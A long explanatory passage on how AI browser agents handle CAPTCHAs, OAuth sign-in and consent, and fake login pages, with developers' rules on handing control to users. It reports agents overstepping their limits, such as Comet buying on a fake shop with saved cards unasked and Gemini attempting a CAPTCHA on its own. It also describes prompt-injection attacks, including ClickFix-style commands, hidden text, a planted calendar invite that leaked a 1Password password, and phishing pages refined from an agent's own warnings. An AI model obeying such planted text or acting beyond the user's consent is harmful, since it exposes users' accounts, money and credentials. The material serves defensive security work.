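Puzzles designed to stop AI agents can restore much of the difference between people's and agents' solve rates. Liu, Luo and colleagues created 27 new types, many of which depend on motion, depth or dragging. People solved 98.8% of them, in 31 seconds on average. The best agent, using GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Judging by its scores, it seems to have attempted a reduced set of 135 puzzles and solved eight, at about $23 per attempt. Some models spent 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle.

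The team kept a new puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%, which partly explains that model's low scores. But the other models also did badly, and giving Gemini 3 Flash more time to reason raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%. With the extra reasoning, the full run of 519 puzzles cost $6.50, or about 40 cents for each puzzle solved. That is at least a hundred times what human solvers charge for ordinary CAPTCHAs. Human solvers might charge more for the new puzzles, but they could still get through, because the puzzles are designed to be easy for people.

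It is also unclear how long such an advantage lasts. A puzzle that defeats general-purpose models may still be easy for software built to solve it, as the small model trained by Zhang and colleagues suggests. The Bern researchers used ten puzzles that ask the visitor to rotate part of a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven right, Help Net Security reports, while a conventional program written for the job solved all ten in a fraction of a second each.

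Agents' pass rates are a poor guide to how well a CAPTCHA stops abuse, because a determined abuser can use specialised software or paid workers instead. A CAPTCHA is most likely to stop an ordinary user's agent that encounters it while fetching a bill and rightly doesn't try to solve it.

Harder puzzles also cause problems for people. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, human participants failed about a third of the image grids. Liu, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may place a disproportionate burden on people with disabilities, and suggest adjustable difficulty and alternatives to visual tasks. Their new puzzles are visual, so the 98.8% success rate doesn't show that blind visitors could solve them. Google is testing an optional check in which a camera records hand movements, according to Kiến Thức, but this would also exclude some people, such as those who cannot make the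 gesture.

Handing a CAPTCHA to the user only helps if the user can complete it. A blind person may rely on an agent because websites are hard to use, and the agent may then ask them to solve a picture puzzle. Sites have to offer these users another way through, such as a non-visual check or help from staff.

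## Sign-in redirects and OAuth consent

When an agent clicks "Log in" on an electricity supplier's website, the site redirects the browser to a separate sign-in provider. If the sign-in succeeds, the browser returns to the site logged in. Many such redirects follow OAuth 2.0, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's photos or email usually asked for their password and logged in as them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and had access to far more of the account than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also locked out every other application that used it. A break-in at any of them exposed the account. OAuth instead gives the application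 an access token, a string that represents particular permissions for a limited time. This token is unrelated to the one a CAPTCHA produces.

### The authorization code flow

OAuth has several variants, and the one that suits most websites is the authorization code flow. In the bill example, the supplier's site is the application asking for access, and the sign-in provider holds the user's login details. The flow has six steps:

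1. **Redirect.** The supplier's site sends the browser to the provider. The link includes the supplier's identifier, the permissions it wants, a return address and a random "state" value.
2. **Sign-in.** The provider checks who the user is, here with a password and a texted code. The supplier never sees the password.
3. **Consent.** The provider shows a consent screen, which might list the user's name and email address as the details to share. It can skip this page if it has already established the user's approval in another way.
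4. **Return.** If the user approves, the provider sends the browser to the return address with a one-time code and the same state value.
5. **Exchange.** The supplier's server sends the code straight to the provider, along with proof of its own identity. The provider checks both and replies with an access token.
6. **Login.** The supplier now knows who has signed in, and starts a session in the browser.

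The provider sends only a code through the browser because other software might read what passes through it. Hardt recommends that the code expire within ten minutes, and the application may use it only once.

The browser follows the redirects automatically, so the agent only has to act on the sign-in page and the consent screen. At the end, the supplier holds the token and the agent has a logged-in browser. OAuth therefore limits what the supplier can get from the provider, but not what the agent can do in the user's account with the supplier. An agent that has signed in to download a bill may also be able to change the tariff or the bank details.

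### The attacks that the checks prevent

An attacker can lure the user to a link that starts a sign-in at the genuine provider but gives the attacker's return address. If the provider accepts that address, it sends the code to the attacker. Some providers make this easier by letting applications register a pattern instead of a full address. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pattern meant to cover every subdomain of a company's site. If the provider lets the wildcard match any characters, it also accepts an address on the attacker's domain that contains the company's name further along. Attackers have exploited such mistakes on real services. Providers must therefore compare the return address with the registered one character by character, with a small exception for apps that run on the user's device.

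The state value prevents a different attack. The attacker signs in at the provider with their own account, keeps the resulting code, and gets the user's browser to open the supplier's return address with that code attached. Without a check, the supplier would log the user in to the attacker's account, and an agent might then enter the user's bank details there. The supplier therefore ties the state value to the browser that started the login and rejects any return that does not carry it. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that many applications skip this check or get it wrong.

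PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange, stops someone who steals an authorization code from exchanging it for a token. *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients* (Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal, 2015) describes a malicious phone app that registers to receive the same kind of return address as a genuine app. The phone may then deliver the code to the malicious app, which exchanges it for a token. A secret built into the genuine app doesn't help, because anyone who downloads the app can extract it. Such attacks had already happened when the standard came out.

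With PKCE, the application creates a new random string of 43 to 128 characters, called the verifier, for every login. It then computes a second string, the challenge:

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function, so nobody can work back from the challenge to the verifier. BASE64URL only turns the result into characters that are safe in a web address. The application sends the challenge with the first redirect and the verifier with the code exchange. The provider repeats the calculation and refuses the exchange if the results differ, so a thief who has only the code, and not the verifier, cannot complete it.

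PKCE also helps applications that can keep a secret, such as the supplier's server. An attacker could start their own login at the supplier and swap in a code stolen from a customer. Without PKCE, the supplier would exchange that code using its own secret and log the attacker in as the customer. With PKCE, the exchange fails because the customer's code is tied to a different verifier. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore require every provider to support PKCE and recommend it for all applications. It can also replace the state check if the application has confirmed that the provider supports PKCE. An attacker who can alter the challenge in the customer's own login request can still get around it.

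### What a model can do, and what code must enforce

A model is good at the parts of a login that vary from site to site. An expired session may appear as a login form, an empty list of bills or a message in the corner of the page, and no fixed rule covers them all. If the provider offers a choice between a work account and a personal one, the model can pick the one the user named. It can detect that the sign-in page is on an unfamiliar domain and stop before anyone types a password.

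A developer shouldn't rely on the model to detect a suspicious domain. The model may miss a one-letter difference, and a fraudulent consent screen may include false assurances that it is legitimate. Ordinary software can check the domain against an approved list, the same way every time, before it releases a password.

The provider and the application check the return address, the state value and the verifier, usually where the agent cannot see them do it. These checks need no judgement because they compare long strings and accept only an exact match.

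An agent can still cause these checks to fail:

- **Changing browsers.** If the agent starts the login and the user finishes it in a browser on another device, the state value won't match. As with Cloudflare's challenges, the user has to take over the agent's own browser.
- **Reloading the return page.** This may submit the one-time code again. Hardt requires the provider to refuse a reused code and recommends cancelling any tokens it has already issued for it. Agents often repeat failed actions, so a developer should have them restart from the supplier's login button instead.
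- **Keeping the code in a log.** Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that codes can remain in the browser's history. The same could happen in an agent's record of the addresses it has visited, so a developer should remove them.

When a login fails, the provider often adds a standard error code to the redirect URL. "temporarily_unavailable" means the provider is overloaded or under maintenance, so trying again later is reasonable. "access_denied" means the user or the provider refused. The agent's software can read the code directly, without using a model to infer the reason from the page.

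### Texted codes and passkeys

A texted code is easy to give to an agent, because the user can read it on their phone and type it into the agent's browser, even if that browser runs on a remote server. But the user could just as easily type it into a fake page, and whoever runs that page could use the code on the real site before it expires.

A passkey is a cryptographic key that the user keeps on a device or in a password manager. To log in, the user unlocks the key, for example with a fingerprint, and the device uses it to sign a request from the site. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that such credentials usually work only on one web address. A look-alike site therefore gets nothing it can use, even if both the user and the agent fail to spot the fake.

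Passkeys are harder to use with an agent on a remote server. The user cannot read a passkey aloud or type it into a form, so they may have to choose another login method or use a browser on their own device. A password manager could use the passkey without asking the user, but then the login would not show that the user was present.

### Reading bills or reading all email

In OAuth, a scope is a permission that an application can request. Suppose the electricity supplier also sends its bills by email. An assistant could finish the task with either a scope from the supplier to read bills or one from the email provider to read all email. The second would also expose medical letters, private conversations and password-reset links for the user's other accounts.

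The service defines the scopes, so an application cannot request a narrower one than the service offers. If the email provider has no scope for messages from a single sender, the assistant has to ask for more access than it needs or get the bill another way. The provider can also grant less than the application requested, but it must then report what it granted. The assistant has to work within that smaller permission and not keep sending the user back to the consent screen until they agree to everything.

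The agent should leave approval of these permissions to the user, even when it could click "Allow" itself. The provider treats the click as the user's consent and generally cannot tell that software made it. The permission may also last for months after the agent has downloaded the bill. A user who asks for one bill has not agreed to share their whole inbox. The agent can explain the scopes in plain language, point out that the request is too broad for the task, and suggest an option that needs less access.

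A common objection is that users will stop reading consent requests if they get too many. South (2025) calls this consent fatigue in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. The paper's example is an agent that adjusts an advertising budget and might make hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody could review each one properly, so people would approve them by reflex. South suggests that users could instead set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, for software to enforce. They could also approve a plain-language goal, which the system would turn into specific permissions. For unusual actions, the agent could send a request to the user's phone and continue other work while it waits. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, objects that such phone approvals cannot keep up with autonomous agents.

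The objection is strong when an agent takes hundreds of separate actions, but weaker for consent screens, which usually appear only when an application first connects or needs new permissions. A user who expects such a request can also decide in advance. If they have told the assistant to connect to the supplier with permission to read bills, software can approve a request that matches that permission exactly. Anything broader should go back to the user. Having a model translate the user's goal into permissions is riskier, because the software will enforce the model's list even if it is too broad. The user should see that list before it takes effect.

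### Three ways to give an agent access

A user can let an agent work in a browser that is already logged in, log it in without showing the model the password, or authorize its application to receive a limited token. They differ in what the site can see and how easily the user can end the access:

| Method | What the site can distinguish | What the user can revoke | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
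| The user's logged-in browser | Very little, since agent and user share a session | The agent's control of the browser, or the whole session | As long as the session lasts and the agent keeps control |
| A login with a password hidden from the model | A separate session, but under the user's name | That session, and any stored password | Until the session expires, or longer if software can log in again |
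| A limited token | Which application is making the request | That application's permission alone | Until the token expires, or longer if the application can renew it |

The user's own browser is the quickest to set up, but it gives the site the least information. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the company's Chrome extension can use the cookies and logged-in sessions in the user's Chrome profile. South writes that it is nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's, and that the agent bypasses the controls that services place on applications' access. If the agent changes the user's tariff by mistake, the supplier's records may show that the customer did it.

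Hiding the password from the model prevents anyone from tricking the model into revealing it, but the agent can still use every page that the login opens. If software stores the password, some of the problems that Hardt described return. Anyone who breaks into the store can log in as the user, who then has to change the password.

A limited token solves more of these problems. The supplier could issue one that can read bills but not change the tariff, and its own server would enforce the limit even if someone misled the model. The user could later cancel that permission without logging out or changing a password. In Hardt's sample reply, the access token lasts an hour. A provider may also issue a refresh token, which lets the application obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, so the permission can last much longer than an hour. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend tokens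 that work only for an application that can prove it holds a certain secret, because anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it.

The main drawback is that the service has to offer such access. If a supplier only has a website, the agent can't use a token there, and the user has to use one of the other two methods.

### OpenAI's account sign-in

OpenAI's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer for ChatGPT users, could save cookies at launch but not use them to sign in to websites, according to the company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) records that account sign-in was added for Plus and Pro plans on August 25, 2026.

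OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives logging in to a utility account to compare plans as one example of a task. The process works as follows:

1. ChatGPT reaches a sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate review model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user can inspect the website's address and a preview of the form, then enters a username and password.
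4. The details go straight to the remote browser. The model working on the task cannot see them, and OpenAI does not store them.
5. The user enters a security code if the site requires one.
6. ChatGPT continues in the logged-in session.

OpenAI keeps the session available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. A user who wanted one bill may therefore leave the agent with access to the account for weeks, depending on the supplier's settings. Clearing the data removes the cookies from the cloud browser, but this does not always end the session on the supplier's side. If the supplier lists active sessions, ending the session there as well is safer.

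Within the account, the main restraint comes from OpenAI. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before actions such as payments or bookings, but the supplier's website does not enforce this. OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the browser if the app can do the task directly, which is good advice when the app's token has limited permissions.

The feature was unreliable at first, at least for the one reviewer who tested it for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The day after its release, the reviewer couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac. Some websites prevented the login, and at other times the controls froze or the login panel didn't appear. It worked better on an iPhone, where the handover worked as it should when one site showed a CAPTCHA. The reviewer took over and passed it after several challenges. The agent then fetched the requested data,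 and the session was also available from the Mac.

### Tokens under the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. South describes it as the leader in adoption among such protocols, although its first design had no authentication at all. Its current rules build on OAuth. If the electricity supplier ran an MCP server for its bills, an assistant could connect like this:

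1. The assistant's software requests a bill without a token.
2. The server refuses, and tells the software which scope it needs and where to find the sign-in provider.
3. The software opens the provider's page in a browser, and the user signs in and approves the scope.
4. The software receives a one-time code, exchanges it for a token and requests the bill again.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also covers assistants that later need more access. If an assistant tries to change the tariff with a read-only token, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. The software can then ask the user for that permission, so the user doesn't have to approve every possible action at the start.

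If the server's refusal doesn't name a scope, the software first requests every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, but a carelessly configured server could list everything, which would make the consent screen far too broad.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) leaves little to judgement. The software must refuse to continue if the provider does not advertise support for PKCE. It must also request a token for one particular server, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. A server that needs data from another service must get a separate token instead of passing on the one it received. So a malicious server that kept the user's token for reading bills could not use that token at the bank.

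A dishonest sign-in provider may trick software that uses several providers into handing over a code from an honest one. To prevent this, the software records which provider it contacted and compares that provider's name with any name in the reply. The names must match exactly, including capitalization and any final slash.

These protections have limits. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules recommend short-lived tokens but don't require them. The Model Context Protocol blog also describes a stable extension that lets organisations manage access centrally instead of leaving each decision to the individual user. This makes sense for a company's own data, but an employee might never see a consent screen.

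### Naming the agent as well as the user

An ordinary token identifies the application and often the user, but not necessarily the agent. South distinguishes impersonation, in which the agent appears to be the user, from delegation, in which the token has one field for the user who gave permission and another for the agent that is acting. With delegation, the supplier could record that a particular assistant downloaded the bill for a particular customer, and could block that assistant without locking the customer out.

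*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes tokens for delegating authority to agents, as an extension of OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging in through another company. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposes two smaller changes: the application would name the agent in its first request, and the agent would prove its identity during the code exchange. In principle, the consent screen could then show the user which agent would get access. This draft expired in February 2026 without a new version, so the IETF lists it as inactive.

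Other drafts have followed. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions and adds evidence of the user's consent. *AI-Auth* (IETF, 2026) criticises the many separate efforts to solve the same problem. Anyone can submit such a draft, so the IETF has not necessarily endorsed it. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) would replace the 2012 OAuth standard, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

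The least settled problem is what happens when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the user's assistant asks a second agent to download the bill and a third to check the figures. Each should get only the permissions its task requires, and the supplier should be able to trace the request back to the user. *AI Identity* concludes that current standards partly cover simple delegation but do not address chains like this.

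South describes two ways to narrow permissions along the chain. An agent can ask a central server for a more limited token each time, which adds delay but makes the permission easier to cancel. Or it can use a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. This is faster, but if the user withdraws permission from the first agent, there is no clear way to cancel the copies that others already hold. South suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. For the electricity bill, a token that allows one download would match the request better than one that allows any number for an hour.

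## Fake CAPTCHAs and fraudulent sign-in pages

OAuth's checks protect a login only if it happens on the provider's real page and the user wants to give the application access. An attacker can get around these checks by building a fake page, or by using the real one to request access for a malicious application.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch a bill linked in an email that seems to come from their electricity supplier. The link opens a CAPTCHA, followed by a login form. This sequence is ordinary, which makes it good cover for an attack. People are used to following the instructions on such pages in order to continue, and so are agents, because most of the pop-ups and login pages they encounter really do have to be dealt with before they can continue the task.

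*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) shows how attackers can exploit this habit in agents designed with extra security. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an ad. When the agent looked for a cookie banner to dismiss, it clicked the fake one, which opened the attacker's page. An attacker can do this just by buying an ad on a website, without controlling the site.

Attackers also put CAPTCHAs in front of fake login forms. The CAPTCHA makes the page look more trustworthy and stops automated security scanners from reaching the form. Barracuda, a security company, found CAPTCHA abuse in 43% of the phishing-kit attacks it examined in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Fake CAPTCHAs are tricking users into running malware on their own devices* (2026). A phishing kit is ready-made software for posing as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or other details.

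### From ClickFix to PromptFix

ClickFix is a trick that gets people to install malware on their own computers. It appeared in late 2023 and early 2024, and often imitates a CAPTCHA:

1. The visitor clicks a button to begin the check.
2. A script in the page copies a command to the visitor's clipboard without saying so.
3. The page tells the visitor to open a system window, paste the text and press Enter.
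4. The command installs the malware.

Microsoft (2025) notes that ClickFix can get past automated security because a person starts the command. Ryan Chapman, an instructor at the SANS Institute, told IT Brew's *The technical controls that stop a ClickFix* that he at first found it hard to believe people would do this. He changed his mind when attackers turned to CAPTCHAs, which have always required people to do odd things. Criminals now sell complete kits from $250 a month, according to Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* (2026).

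In May 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *AI ClickFix*, a post on Embrace The Red, that the trick also works on AI models. He had Claude 3.7 Sonnet operate a computer, including the terminal, a window for typing commands. The model opened a page with a fake check, followed the instructions and ran the command. It rarely refused, and almost never did after Rehberger reworded the page so that it no longer resembled an ordinary CAPTCHA. He suspects that the original wording had triggered Claude's training to hand CAPTCHAs to the user. If so, that training only helps when the model recognises the page as a CAPTCHA. The post gives no success rate and records no response from Anthropic.

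Three months later Guardio, a company that sells protection against scams, published tests of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in *Scamlexity*. In one test, the user asked Comet to deal with a message containing what looked like a link to blood test results. The link led to a CAPTCHA, which Comet was supposed to leave to the user. But the page also contained text, invisible to people, that described the CAPTCHA as a special one that an agent could solve. Comet clicked the button, which downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but a real attacker could have used malware.

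Guardio calls this PromptFix. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in a page or file to make an AI model follow their instructions. Unlike ClickFix, it works even if the agent has no terminal, because one click is enough.

The other two tests used ordinary scams with no hidden text. In the first, Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout, but in others it filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking. In the second, Guardio sent an email with a link to a real phishing page that imitated the bank Wells Fargo. Comet opened the link and prompted the user to enter their login details. Involving the user didn't help, because they had never seen the sender's suspicious address and had reason to trust a page that their own browser had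 opened.

Guardio doesn't say how often any of the attacks worked, so its results show what can happen but not how likely it is. The report includes no response from Perplexity.

### Newer tests of fake login pages

In *AgenticBlabbering*, Guardio later used Comet's own explanations to improve a fake login page. It asked Comet to log in to a pet shop account and submit a refund form, starting with a deliberately crude page. Comet warned that the page looked like phishing and gave its reasons. A second AI system revised the page to address them, and the cycle repeated until Comet entered the login details on the fourth version, after less than four minutes. Guardio recommends that agents stop without explaining why. That would make an attacker's work harder, but users need some explanation. A short warning of suspected phishing reveals less to an attacker than a list of the page's flaws.

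*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents respond to a false demand to log in. The researchers copied 80 real webpages and added a pop-up that presented a login as necessary to continue, although it also had a close button. They gave the agents ordinary tasks, such as finding information, and made-up personal details. Across four models, the agents clicked the fake login button in 93% of runs and entered personal details in 86%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. The researchers used GPT-4o to test and refine the pop-up's wording for each page in advance, so a cruder pop-up might deceive agents less often.

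*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates with newer models. It tested six models on 363 rebuilt scam websites. The agents took the step the scammer wanted, such as making a payment, in 11% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the other four models fell in between. On phishing pages that asked for login details, the average rate was 7%.

Newer models may not account for the whole difference between 86% and 7%. Wu and colleagues made sure every site displayed a sign of fraud before the final step, while Guo and colleagues optimised their pop-ups to seem plausible. An attacker who refines a page as Guardio did could probably succeed more than 7% of the time.

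The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the scams. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was fraudulent, they identified 97% of the scams, including most of those that had deceived them during a task. In 45% of the runs where the scam succeeded, the agent mentioned a specific risk but went ahead anyway. Agents often justified their actions by citing the user's request, but a request to book a rental doesn't authorise every fee the website adds.

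Adding one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams, reduced the success rate of scams by 24 percentage points in the three models tested this way. It also reduced completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. That is a good trade-off for tasks involving money or passwords, but the model still decides whether to trust a site.

### Consent phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker registers a malicious application with a provider and sends the user a link to the provider's genuine consent screen. If the user accepts, the application gets access to the user's account.

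Checking the domain doesn't help because the sign-in page is real, and a passkey will work normally for the same reason. The OAuth checks can all succeed too, because the application that requested the token belongs to the attacker.

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrates a version in which even the first link leads to a genuine Microsoft domain:

1. The attacker builds a chatbot with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product, and sends the user a link to it.
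2. The user clicks "Login", and Microsoft's consent screen shows the malicious application's request.
3. The user accepts, receives a numeric code from another genuine Microsoft service, and types it into the chatbot.
4. The chatbot receives the token and forwards it to the attacker. This happens on Microsoft's servers, so the user's own web traffic shows no connection to the attacker.

Microsoft had already tightened its default rules in July 2025. Ordinary users could no longer give an application access to all their files, but they could still let one belonging to their own organisation read and send their email. To exploit this, an attacker needed access to an account in the organisation. Certain administrators could still approve any permission a user can delegate, even for an outside application. Microsoft announced a further change for late October that would close most of the gap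 for ordinary users, but not for administrators. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* reports that Microsoft also confirmed plans to address CoPhish itself.

Datadog's demonstration targeted people. Wu and colleagues tested agents on a group of scams that combined consent phishing with theft from cryptocurrency wallets, and the agents went ahead in 4% to 17% of runs, depending on the model. Even a low rate is a concern when one click can expose a whole mailbox. Software that compares the requested scopes with what the user agreed to in advance should also check the application's identifier, not just its name, because an attacker can choose a familiar name.

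### What each defence misses

A list of approved domains keeps software from releasing a password to a fake page, even one that is an hour old. A list of known bad sites is much weaker. Google Safe Browsing, active in Comet, blocked neither the fake shop nor the fake bank page. Wu and colleagues cite research finding that it flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. Attackers can also hide from scanners. Microsoft (2026) describes ClickFix pages that show the fake check mainly to visitors whose browser looks like a genuine one on a Mac.

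The model's own judgment is a poor substitute for these checks. In tests by Wu and colleagues, only 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the web address alone, and hiding the address made little difference. A list of approved sites does not stop consent phishing, or a fake CAPTCHA that an attacker has planted on a legitimate site.

A password manager checks the domain automatically if it fills in a password only on the site where the user saved it. It would not have filled in the password on the fake Wells Fargo page, but the user could still have typed it in when Comet asked. Card details have less protection because a browser may fill them in on any shop's site, as Comet did on the fake shop's site.

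An agent that can open the user's password manager can also leak passwords to an attacker. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the user asked Comet to handle a calendar invitation. Hidden text in the invitation said that the normal button was broken and directed Comet to another. Comet then opened the website of the password manager 1Password, where the user's unlocked browser extension logged it in. Comet revealed a stored password and sent it to an address the researchers controlled. In a second version, it took over the whole 1Password account.

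Zenity reported the problem to both companies in November 2025. 1Password did not consider it a flaw in its product, but added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to ask before filling in a password. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made Comet ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from chosen sites. Zenity considers site blocking the strongest of Perplexity's changes because it works regardless of what text the agent has read. But users have to list the sites themselves, and 1Password's new protections are also off by default.

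Blocks in code can have gaps too. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that after Perplexity blocked Comet from opening files on the user's computer, the researchers twice got around the block by writing the file's address differently.

Limits on running commands are the most direct defence against ClickFix. An agent that fetches bills doesn't need a terminal, so the developer can leave it out. Organisations can disable the Windows Run dialog, stop websites from using the clipboard, and restrict which scripts may run. Filters that look for a suspicious download are less reliable. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Attack Hides VBScript Payload in Browser Cache* describes an October 2026 campaign in which the page stored the malicious script, disguised as an image, on the computer before the victim ran the command. Running the agent on an isolated machine limits the damage, but Rehberger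 points out that the machine may still hold passwords or other secrets. None of these limits stops an agent from entering a password on a fake page.

Asking the user to confirm can stop a payment or a consent request that the agent has misjudged, provided the user can see what they are approving. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, asked permission to click an element without saying which one or why, so users could not tell a normal click from one that an attacker had caused. A useful request would name the site, the application and the exact action. Ordinary software should fill in these details rather than the model, because a deceived model may describe a fake page as genuine. Confirmation also protects less if the agent asks too often, because users get tired of the requests and approve them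 without checking.

Handing CAPTCHAs to the user has a similar weakness, because an agent that correctly hands over every CAPTCHA will also hand over fake ones. Its message to the user should therefore show the site's address and how the agent got there. The message could also repeat Microsoft's advice, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, that a CAPTCHA should not ask anyone to run code.

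## Developers' rules on asking, handing over and refusing

An agent can involve the user through a handover, where the agent stops and the user completes the step, or a confirmation, where the user approves the step and the agent carries it out. OpenAI and Google use both, but they differ on which one a CAPTCHA requires, and OpenAI has changed its rule since 2025.

### OpenAI's rules in 2025

OpenAI released Operator, one of its first agents, on January 23, 2025. *Introducing Operator* (OpenAI, 2025) says the agent was trained to "proactively ask the user to take over" for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. In this takeover mode, Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what the user typed. Other significant actions, such as sending an email or placing an order, needed only the user's confirmation before the last step. OpenAI also trained Operator to decline some tasks, including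 bank transactions.

OpenAI did not always distinguish between asking the user for confirmation and handing over control. On its page about the model behind Operator, OpenAI wrote that the model "seeks user confirmation" before responding to a CAPTCHA. Taken literally, this would let the agent solve the CAPTCHA once the user agreed.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report, gives evidence for involving the user. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks, and it made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially serious, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that asking the user to confirm actions reduced the risk by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of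 the cases where it should have.

On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also had a "watch mode" that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. A user who is watching can catch errors that no rule anticipates, but saves little time by delegating the task.

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator on July 17, 2025, and kept most of these rules. It paused at logins and prompted the user to take over the browser, and OpenAI advised users not to type passwords into the chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it. OpenAI believes the true rate is higher, because many of the recorded failures were mistakes in the test. For payments, high-stakes messages and changes to sharing permissions, the agent asked at least 99.9% of the time.

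These figures count only the times the agent failed to ask, not how often it asked unnecessarily. They include no separate result for CAPTCHAs. The screenshots of ChatGPT agent ticking a Cloudflare checkbox date from the same month.

### The rules in 2026

OpenAI's guide for developers, as it stood in December 2026, has three levels:

- The user must take over for the final step of changing a password, and for "bypassing browser or website safety barriers", such as a paywall or a browser's security warning.
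- The agent must ask every time, immediately before it acts, for steps such as making a payment, deleting data, changing account permissions or "solving CAPTCHA challenges".
- Approval in the user's original request can be enough for other steps, such as uploading files or "logging in to a site the user asked to visit".

An earlier version of OpenAI's guide, from June 2026, already had the same levels.

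OpenAI therefore lets a developer's agent solve a CAPTCHA if the user agrees each time, which is looser than Operator's takeover rule. It is hard to see why a paywall requires a handover and a CAPTCHA does not, since both are the site's restrictions. The user has no more right than the agent to get around a paywall, so a handover only makes sense if it lets the user subscribe, log in or drop the task.

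OpenAI counts passwords and one-time codes as sensitive data, so the agent may use only those that the user has provided or explicitly authorized. The agent also needs approval before it types them, because OpenAI treats typing into a form as sending. This makes sense because a page can read a field before anyone presses "Log in". For example, someone who asks for their electricity bill has approved a visit to the supplier's site, but not the use of a password that the agent finds in their notes.

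OpenAI's list has no separate entry for terms of service or OAuth consent screens. Accepting terms would probably count as representing the user to a third party, and approving an application's access would probably count as changing account permissions. OpenAI requires confirmation every time for both categories. Its main guide also says that text on a page "cannot grant permission", so a notice that the user's assistant may accept the terms does not authorize it to do so.

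Google's rules rely more on a separate safety system. Its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (October 7, 2025) describes two safeguards. Google trained the model to follow a developer's instructions to ask before high-stakes actions, and a monitoring system checks the model's actions and can require confirmation or block them.

Google's 2026 guide keeps this arrangement and lists seven built-in policies for the safety system. One of them "prevents the model from autonomously accepting Terms of Service". Developers can turn off some policies, but the system may still ask for confirmation.

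None of the seven policies mentions CAPTCHAs or logins. Google covers both in a sample instruction, which developers have to add to their own agents. It requires the agent to ask before logging in to any account. For CAPTCHAs, the wording is "You MUST NEVER attempt to solve or bypass the following", but the next sentence is "You must ask the user to confirm before performing these actions." A ban leaves the user nothing to confirm, so a model could take the second sentence as permission to solve the CAPTCHA if the user agrees. Developers can remove the doubt by writing that users must complete the CAPTCHA themselves, and by giving the model a function for handing over control.

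Anthropic may follow the stricter rule too, if Rehberger is right about Claude's training to hand over CAPTCHAs.

### How a rule can fail elsewhere in the system

On the day Google released its Gemini 2.5 model for operating browsers, a public demo seemed to show it solving one of Google's own CAPTCHAs. The agent, asked to summarise a debate on the technology forum Hacker News, went to Google Search first and was shown a grid of pictures. Willison (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use can solve Google’s own CAPTCHAs* that the model solved several rounds without being asked to. A VentureBeat reporter who tried the demo with a search for solar lights also credited Gemini with passing a CAPTCHA.

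In a correction the same day, Willison (2025) explained that Browserbase, which hosted the demo's browser, had solved the CAPTCHA. Its built-in solver finished while Gemini was still working out how to solve it. VentureBeat's reporter probably saw Browserbase's solver at work too.

Despite the correction, Gemini was still partly at fault. The log in the original post shows that it planned to click the squares with motorcycles and then tried a "Skip" button, without asking the user. But even following a handover rule would not have helped, because the browser service could solve the CAPTCHA before the user saw it.

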